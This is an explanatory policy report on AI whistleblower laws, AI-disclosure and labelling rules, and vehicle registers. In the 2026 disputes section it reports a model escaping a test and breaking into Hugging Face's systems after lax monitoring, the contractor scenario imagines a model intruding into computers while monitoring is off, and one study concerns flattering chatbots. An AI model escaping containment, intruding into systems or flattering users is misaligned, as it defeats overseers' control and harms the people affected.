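Some critics object to the whistleblower clauses for the opposite reason. *More on SB 53*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that they have "serious side-effects" and that California law already protected whistleblowers well. But that law covered only reports of illegal conduct, and the main reason to add the clauses was to protect people who report dangers that are legal.

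### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The leading federal proposal would protect more people and let them report more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report either of two kinds of problem.

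An "AI security vulnerability" is a failure or lapse in security that could let someone acquire a leading AI system by theft or other means. An engineer could therefore report an unsecured server holding model weights before anyone had stolen them. This part of the bill applies only to systems at or beyond the state of the art at the time.

The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or threshold of computing power, so it could protect someone who reports a dangerous medical tool from a small company that SB 53 would not cover.

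The whistleblower could go to a superior, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. If the employer retaliated, the whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor under the procedure that already protects airline employees, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require private arbitration first.

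The bill's supporters worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amendments on behalf of two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). They fear that a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite any response in its defence, even a cosmetic one. The bill reduces the problem somewhat by protecting a person who reasonably believes that a violation occurred. But deleting the phrase would be simpler, and the law for federal employees has worked without it for decades.

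The bill would also give staff of independent evaluation organisations no claim against a developer that retaliated against them. These researchers may test an unreleased model under an agreement between their own employer and the developer, but the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

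The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a precedent for the risk of drafting whistleblower protection too narrowly. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the act, many of them because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

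Many researchers at AI companies hold work visas that depend on their employer, so a dismissal can force them to leave the country. AIWI and CARMA therefore also propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and letting the worker stay while the complaint is pending. Like California, they would presume retaliation if a company punished someone within 90 days of a report. They also propose fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be up to $50 million, compared with $10,000 in California.

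Congress has not enacted the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues called this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protection. In late August, supporters were still pressing for a vote. The whistleblower bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

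### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, but the state's general employment law already gives more protection than SB 53 does. That law covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person can be enough to qualify.

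Illinois's SB 315 includes whistleblower protection, which takes effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Until then, employees of AI companies there can rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which already covers reports of dangers that break no law.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act without whistleblower protection. Later, on 9 October 2026, Trahan introduced a separate bill with Democrat Jan Schakowsky and Republican Tom Kean to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Schakowsky's office. That jurisdiction includes most commercial companies.

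### The EU's reporting tool

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, then use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the case. AIWI advised the AI Office on the tool, which Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel.

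For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but no new protection from dismissal. That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Whistleblower Directive began to apply to breaches of the AI Act. Contractors and their staff now have the same protection as employees.

Like the old Californian rules, the Directive covers breaches of law, not dangers in general. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A practice that is lawful in the United States may therefore be a breach in Europe. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool to send the AI Office a report, but would probably struggle to use European employment law to challenge a dismissal in California.

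### A contractor reports a lawful danger

Suppose a frontier developer hires a self-employed tester to examine a model that it already sells in the United States and Europe. She discovers that the company saves money by switching off a monitoring system at night. The system detects when the model is breaking into other people's computers. No US law requires this monitoring, and the company's published framework does not mention it. She believes the model could disable a hospital's computers and kill several patients. She reports this to a federal agency, and the developer ends her contract.

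Whether she has a claim depends mainly on where she works. Suppose instead that she works in Paris and reports to the AI Office.

| Law | Does it cover a contractor? | Does it cover this danger? | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | No | No: too few deaths for SB 53, and no violation for section 1102.5 | No |
| New York: general employment law (the RAISE Act adds nothing) | Yes | Yes | Probably |
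| Illinois: general whistleblower law, until SB 315 takes effect | Only if a court treats her as an employee | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, if enacted | No whistleblower protection | No whistleblower protection | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes, if the practice breaches the duty to reduce systemic risks | Probably |

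In California, small changes to the facts would protect employees but not the contractor, even though she does the same work and may know more about the danger. If the company's framework had promised constant monitoring, any employee could safely report the breach to the government. If the danger had threatened a hundred patients in one attack, a safety employee could safely report it without identifying any violation.

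### The disputes of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. According to *AI Companies Dismiss Safety Warnings in Pursuit of Profits*, a statement from the advocacy group Demand Progress, she had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her warnings and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Either way, SB 53's clause on catastrophic risk would be little help to her, because harm to individual chatbot users is not one of the listed ways a catastrophe can occur. She would instead need to show that she had reported a suspected violation of law.

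A larger dispute followed in the autumn, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

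Part of the dispute concerns the researchers' conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

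SB 53 would probably not protect those conversations, whatever they contained, because an outside researcher is not among the recipients the law covers. But if the three warned managers about a catastrophic danger or a suspected violation, and this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Citing the *New York Times*, they also wrote that two employees had earlier warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Months later, one of the company's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems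 of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

If this account is accurate, people inside the company saw the weakness well before the incident. It is much less clear that they could safely have warned the state, because they would have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe or a violation, such as OpenAI breaking a promise in its safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues use the same incident to argue for a federal standard of "substantial and specific" danger.

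Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the companies currently have sole control over what outsiders hear about safety failures. SB 53 changes this only a little, because it exempts whistleblower reports from the state's public-records law. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports each year from 1 January 2027, which should give a first indication of whether employees use the new rights.

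### Rewards, wider coverage and secrets

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would pay whistleblowers a reward. Rewards have helped to uncover fraud, and AI employees have unusually large sums to lose. Gitau and colleagues estimate from self-reported figures that the median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether "back pay" includes shares that an employee has yet to earn. If it does not, a year's double back pay under the federal bill would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for that engineer, while the equity lost might be worth several years' salary.

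Rewards like the SEC's would not solve this. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so a whistleblower who reported a single violation would get nothing. Even without the threshold, a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, little more than half a year's pay for the median engineer. Someone who reported a danger that broke no law would also get nothing, because there would be no penalty to share. Until AI laws carry much larger penalties, it makes more sense to guarantee that whistleblowers can recover lost equity.

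Wider protection raises concerns about secrecy. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to limit who may make one, because a contractor who tells the Attorney General about a danger reveals no more than an employee who makes the same report. LawAI suggests that reports go to a designated government office experienced in handling sensitive information, which would address much of the industry's concern.

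Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose trade secrets to officials, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any lawful act" of providing information and does not extend that immunity. A company could therefore argue that an engineer who revealed a trade secret to report a danger that broke no law had acted unlawfully and was not protected. A sentence extending the immunity to reports of substantial danger would remove that argument.

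Public disclosure is the hardest case. Ganz and Koch advise against general protection for leaks to the press, but they joined Gitau and colleagues in proposing a narrow exception. It would exclude classified information and apply if earlier reports had failed, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. The first two conditions resemble the EU's rules and are fairly easy to defend. The third is riskier because almost any frightened employee could reasonably expect retaliation, and a technical detail that helps an attacker stays public even if the employee was wrong.

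## Does it help people to be told that AI is in use?

Telling people that AI is in use helps them most when they can act on it, for example by challenging a refused contract. European data-protection law gives people a right of that kind. Labelling pictures as AI-made makes viewers doubt that the events shown took place, but labelling arguments as AI-written barely changes how persuasive they are. Admitting to AI use also lowers people's trust, which gives companies a reason not to disclose it. In New York City, where employers must disclose certain hiring software, researchers found few that had done so.

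### Three duties with different purposes

A person may encounter AI three times in an hour while asking a shop's chat window about a late parcel, scrolling past a picture of a flood and applying for a job. Each case calls for a different disclosure.

Under a disclosure rule, a shop that uses a chatbot would have to tell customers that a machine is answering. Customers can then ask for a human, hold back private details or give less weight to the chatbot's sympathy. But they can't tell from the notice whether the chatbot's answers are right.

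Under a disclosure rule, anyone who posts an AI-made picture of a flood would have to label it. Viewers mostly want to know whether the flood happened, and the label is only partial evidence of that. A newspaper can illustrate a real flood with a generated picture, and someone can pass off a genuine photograph of an old flood as a new one without needing a label.

The employer would have to tell the applicant that it used software in the decision about her. She could then correct wrong data, ask a person to review the decision or bring a discrimination claim. She needs this notice more than the customer needs his, because she can't tell from a rejection whether software produced it.

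### Data protection as the precedent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people what they do with their personal data. Article 13 covers data an organisation collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Under Article 15, a person can later ask what data the organisation holds and receive a copy. If the organisation makes fully automated decisions with serious effects, all three articles require it to disclose this and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

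Article 22 restricts the decisions themselves. People have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

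The word "solely" in Article 22 left a gap, because a credit agency could argue that it only calculated scores and left the decision to the lender, while the lender could point to an employee who had signed the refusal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed this gap in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score that the lender seriously weighs against other evidence remains outside Article 22.

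The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with explanations of automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. According to the Court, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. She still had no explanation after that decision, and the dispute over enforcing it went to the Court of Justice.

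On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, clearly enough for her to understand and challenge the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points out that the company did not have to hand over its algorithm. A complex formula would not have been enough, because few customers could follow it. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A customer who learns that she would have passed with two fewer late payments can check those payments against her bank statements.

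A company also cannot refuse to provide an explanation just by claiming trade secrets. It must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling is easier to apply to a credit score with a few dozen inputs than to a large language model. An employer that asks a general-purpose model to rank CVs may not know which facts determined the ranking, and the model's explanation may be wrong. The employer could still follow the court's suggestion by changing one fact on the CV, running the model again several times and checking whether the ranking changes.

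### Few people read notices

Most people do not read the notices that data-protection law requires. The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. According to their abstract, reproduced by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" button. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although reading it at a normal speed would have taken about half an hour. The average reading time for the terms of service was 51 seconds, when they required 15 to 17 minutes.

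The researchers had hidden two absurd clauses in the terms. One let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to give up their first-born child. UConn Today, a university news service, reports that 98 per cent of participants agreed to both without raising concerns.

The participants were students with nothing at stake, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over. This time the terms of membership included giving up a kidney, according to York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022). The older group was no more careful than the students, and 77.6 per cent accepted the privacy policy without opening it, according to YFile, the university's newsletter.

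Defenders of notices reply that notices serve others besides the public. A privacy policy commits a company to a written account of what it does, and the US Federal Trade Commission has long treated false statements in such policies as deceptive practices. Journalists and rivals can also read the policies that customers skip. Litigants benefit too. The Austrian customer used her right of access because she had a dispute, and the resulting judgment applies to every credit agency in the EU.

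This reply works only if somebody reads the notices and can act on what they find. It also matters less for AI than for privacy policies, because many AI disclosures are a single line that takes seconds to read, such as "You are chatting with an AI system".

### The AI rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure of AI conversation partners and AI-generated content, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. It took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus kept that date, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses, but made one concession on marking such content.

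| What Article 50 requires | Who must do it | Main exceptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Developers | The fact is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect | Developers | Standard editing tools | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric features | Deployers | Some law-enforcement uses | 2 August 2026 |
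| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Lighter duty for evident art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-made text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | A human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

The later date in the table passed only this month. Compliance Hub notes that developers had four months to add machine-readable marks to existing systems, but deployers got no extra time for their own disclosures. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, nobody has to label content published before August.

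The Act doesn't specify what a good label or mark looks like. In June the European Commission published a voluntary code with practical steps for developers and deployers (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies may comply in other ways, but Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for proving compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). The Commission also consulted in May on draft guidelines for all of Article 50.

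The exemption for edited text will probably remove many labels. A news site can publish an article written by a model without a label if an editor checks it and the publisher takes responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense if the purpose of labels is accuracy, because a responsible editor protects readers better than a label does. It is less useful to readers who want to know who wrote the article.

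The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people such as job applicants and borrowers that AI took part in a decision about them. This duty is in a separate article from Article 50, and it goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR because it applies even if a human makes the final decision. The Omnibus postponed it to December 2027. Until then, Europeans have to rely on the GDPR, and a company can avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by keeping a human meaningfully involved.

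California has several narrower laws. One, in force since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must repeat the disclosure at least every three hours. Injured users can sue.

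California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, offer users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The legislature moved the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

Utah law requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers to say so if a customer clearly asks. Customers who don't suspect they are dealing with AI won't ask, so this rule protects them less than it protects customers who do. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose their use of generative AI without being asked, but since a 2025 amendment this applies only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice.

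Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory use, according to the employment lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026). An Illinois applicant who learns that an employer used AI therefore also has a claim if the software discriminated against her.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record with such a duty. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to "automated employment decision tools", software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results on its website and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

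Each audit calculates impact ratios by sex and race. If software selects 30 per cent of the women who apply and 40 per cent of the men, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. US discrimination law has a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested how much of this information reached job seekers. In October and November 2023, they had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They then verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

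| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have notified candidates by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

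The law's definition makes violations even harder to identify. The law covers an employer only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no notice cannot tell whether the employer owed one.

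Employers may also have a good reason to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study believed that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, but a discrimination lawsuit that relied on the published audit could cost far more.

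The New York State Comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and, in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that in one call, staff told a caller posing as a victim to complain to the employer.

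The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, and the department had taken their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It was therefore checking employers that had disclosed something. Employers that had posted nothing were not checked unless somebody complained, which applicants who had received no notice had little reason to do.

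The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

The law did produce useful information for experts. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 public audit reports to study how auditors had carried them out, and the city's own review started from outside researchers' lists. This supports the argument that disclosures serve people other than those they are written for. But the experts had to search company websites for each report because the city keeps no central register, and they could study only what employers had chosen to publish.

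### What labels change

Experiments suggest that telling people a chatbot is AI does little to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels with 2,610 people who interacted with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Participants saw no label, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or that warning with a description of the likely impact. The AI notice had no measurable effect. The two warnings lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on whether participants followed the advice.

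One explanation is that most participants already knew they were talking to AI. A notice matters more to a lonely person who believes that a human is writing back. The experiment gives more reason not to rely on notices to fix bad advice than to do without them.

Labels on written arguments do no better at reducing persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference.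 A British experiment, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), found that readers rated a labelled article as less accurate but did not change their support for the policy it discussed.

Readers may be right to ignore the label, because an argument for paying college athletes is as good as its reasons, whoever wrote it. A picture is different because viewers treat it as evidence that something happened.

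Labels on AI images can make people less likely to believe that the events shown took place. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. One group saw three of the AI images labelled "AI-generated", another saw three labelled "Misleading", and a third saw no labels. Participants then rated whether each event had taken place. Each label lowered the rating of a labelled image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations.

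The labels also raised belief in unlabelled images, by 0.019 on the same scale, or 0.057 standard deviations. People seem to reason that a platform would have labelled a fake. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this an implied authenticity effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 participants, in which labelling only some AI images also made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

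How much harm this does depends on which unlabelled images people believe more. In the German experiment, belief in real photographs rose by 0.024, which is welcome. Belief in unlabelled fakes rose by only 0.011, a difference that could be due to chance. If that figure is right, eight unlabelled fakes would together gain about as much belief as one labelled fake loses. Platforms may well miss eight fakes for every one they label, although people who rarely see a label may draw fewer conclusions from its absence.

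Labels can also mislead people about whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU true and false claims, some with real photographs and some with AI images. The results suggested that people used the labels as a shortcut for "false" instead of thinking harder about every claim.

With labels, participants rejected 84.9 per cent of the false claims that came with AI images, compared with 82.1 per cent without. But they also rejected more of the true claims with AI images and believed more of the false claims with real photographs. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true from false, though this decline only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also had to write their own true captions for AI images because they found too few real examples. Still, *The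 Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels reduced belief in true posts.

### When honesty costs trust

Disclosure affects how people see the discloser as well as the content. For *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all of them, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell by 16 per cent for a professor who graded with AI, 18 per cent for a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use and 20 per cent for a graphic designer.

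Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when the discloser said that a human had checked the work or that AI had only proofread it. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to people seeing AI use as less legitimate, because they still expect human effort in work such as writing and grading.

Exposure by somebody else reduced trust even further. Suppose that disclosure reduces investors' trust in a company by 18 per cent and exposure would reduce it by 30 per cent. The second figure is invented, since the size of the gap will vary. The company then loses less trust on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below 18 ÷ 30, or 60 per cent. For a cover letter or an advertisement, the real chance is probably much lower.

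A legal duty does not solve this problem unless somebody enforces it. If every designer complied, clients could not punish one for disclosing by hiring another who stayed silent. If only half complied, they would lose customers to the rest. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) suggests that a mandatory policy could work if strict enforcement, for instance with AI detectors, made exposure a real threat. But detectors make mistakes, and a false accusation could damage trust in an honest writer more than a true disclosure would.

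The machine-readable marks in Article 50 are a better answer. The developer of an image generator has little to lose by marking its output, because everyone knows what the product does. The mark makes it easier to catch a deployer who hides the image's origin. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that a screenshot removes the common kind of mark stored in a file's metadata. Marks embedded in the pixels are harder to remove, but a person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch them off, so the people most determined to deceive are the least likely to leave a mark.

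Suspicion also hurts people who do not use AI. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Participants who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so some participants may have suspected the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet. But if suspicion does drive customers away, honest publishers would benefit from proving that their pictures are real, and a duty to label AI content does not help them do that.

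### Compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure law must also comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Opponents of labelling laws argue that a state may not force a film-maker to put a warning on a satire or a company to criticise its own product.

The usual legal basis for requiring disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. The requirement must reasonably relate to preventing deception and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

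A requirement to disclose a true fact can fail that test if the disclosure takes up too much space. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California rule requiring unlicensed pregnancy centres to state in their advertisements that they had no medical licence. The statement was 29 words long, and some centres would have had to print it in up to 13 languages. The court held that the rule was probably unconstitutional because the statement could drown out a centre's own message.

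California lost a case over political deepfakes on similar grounds. A 2024 state law on deceptive election content allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the biggest text in the video. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, sued and showed that the label would have filled the whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025.

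These cases suggest that some of these duties are more likely to be struck down than others. A line telling a customer that a chatbot is AI is short, factual and part of a commercial service, so it fits *Zauderer* well. A notice that software will rank a job application does too. Visible labels on political videos are much more vulnerable, because they change the speaker's message and because courts protect political speech most strongly. An invisible mark doesn't change the message, so the state can better argue that the burden is small.

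Evidence about the effects of labels could also matter in court. If a state defends labels as a way to keep AI-written propaganda from persuading voters, it will have to explain the results of Gallegos and colleagues. It has an easier case if it claims only that customers should not mistake a machine for a person, because a notice prevents that mistake even if the customer then follows the machine's advice.

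## What do registers of vehicles, drones and data processing achieve?

A register is useful when an authority can match each entry to a real object and act on it. Vehicle registers meet both conditions, and carmakers use them to write to the owners of defective cars, though about a third of the cars in US recalls are still unrepaired more than a year later. The US drone register has more than 800,000 entries, but for years police had to wait about two days to learn who owned a drone. The European Union once required organisations to register their data processing with an authority, but abolished the duty in 2018 because it cost too much and gave too little protection.

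### What a register needs

The researchers who studied New York City's hiring law searched hundreds of websites. A central register would have made that search unnecessary, but only if it met five conditions. Car registers meet these conditions so easily that people rarely notice them.

A registration law has to cover objects that people can count. Cars are easy to count, but two clerks may disagree on whether a shop that keeps customer addresses for deliveries and for advertising has one use of data or two. Each object also needs an identifier that stays with it through sales and repairs, and a responsible person whom the authority can find. Somebody has to check that the entry exists, because otherwise careless owners will never make one. The authority or someone else also needs a use for the entry, such as sending a recall letter or a fine.

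### Cars and recalls

Cars sold in the United States since the early 1980s carry a 17-character vehicle identification number, or VIN. The first three characters identify the manufacturer, the tenth gives the model year and the last few distinguish the individual car. The ninth is a check digit calculated from the other sixteen, which lets a computer catch most typing errors. A car keeps its VIN for life but may have several number plates, so the state's record links the current plate to the VIN and to the owner's name and address.

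Owners have to register their vehicles before driving them on public roads, and most renew every year or two. Police can see a missing plate from across the street. Authorities also use registration to enforce other duties. Germany, for example, will not register a car until an insurer confirms that it is covered. When a speed camera photographs a plate, the authority uses the register to find out where to send the fine.

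Recalls depend on the same record. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and then has 60 days to write to the owners. It knows the identification numbers of the defective cars but often not who owns them now, so most manufacturers buy owner data from firms that collect it from state motor-vehicle departments. The owner takes the car to a dealer for a free repair, and the manufacturer reports the recall's progress to NHTSA every quarter.

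NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate, weighted towards larger recalls, of 65.8 per cent for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) reports an average of 73.4 per cent for recalls begun in 2024, but the annual figure has ranged from about 61 to 74 per cent since 2014 with no steady trend.

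Recalls of tyres, child seats and separately sold equipment do worse than vehicle recalls. NHTSA attributes this mainly to state vehicle registration, which makes owners easier to find. The comparison is good evidence that the register helps, but it doesn't show how much, because owners may also respond differently to a recall. A parent may throw away an old child seat when the letter arrives, while a car owner has more reason to get the car repaired.

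Recall completion depends heavily on a car's age. It is around 87 per cent for cars up to three years old and falls as they get older. Older cars change hands more often and are taken to the manufacturer's dealers less. In older recalls, up to 30 per cent of the unrepaired cars get a new owner or address every year. In one pilot study, door-to-door canvassers found that nearly half of the owner registration information was wrong, mostly because owners had sold their cars or moved. A register that was accurate on the day of sale can therefore have the wrong owner or address when a part breaks ten years later.

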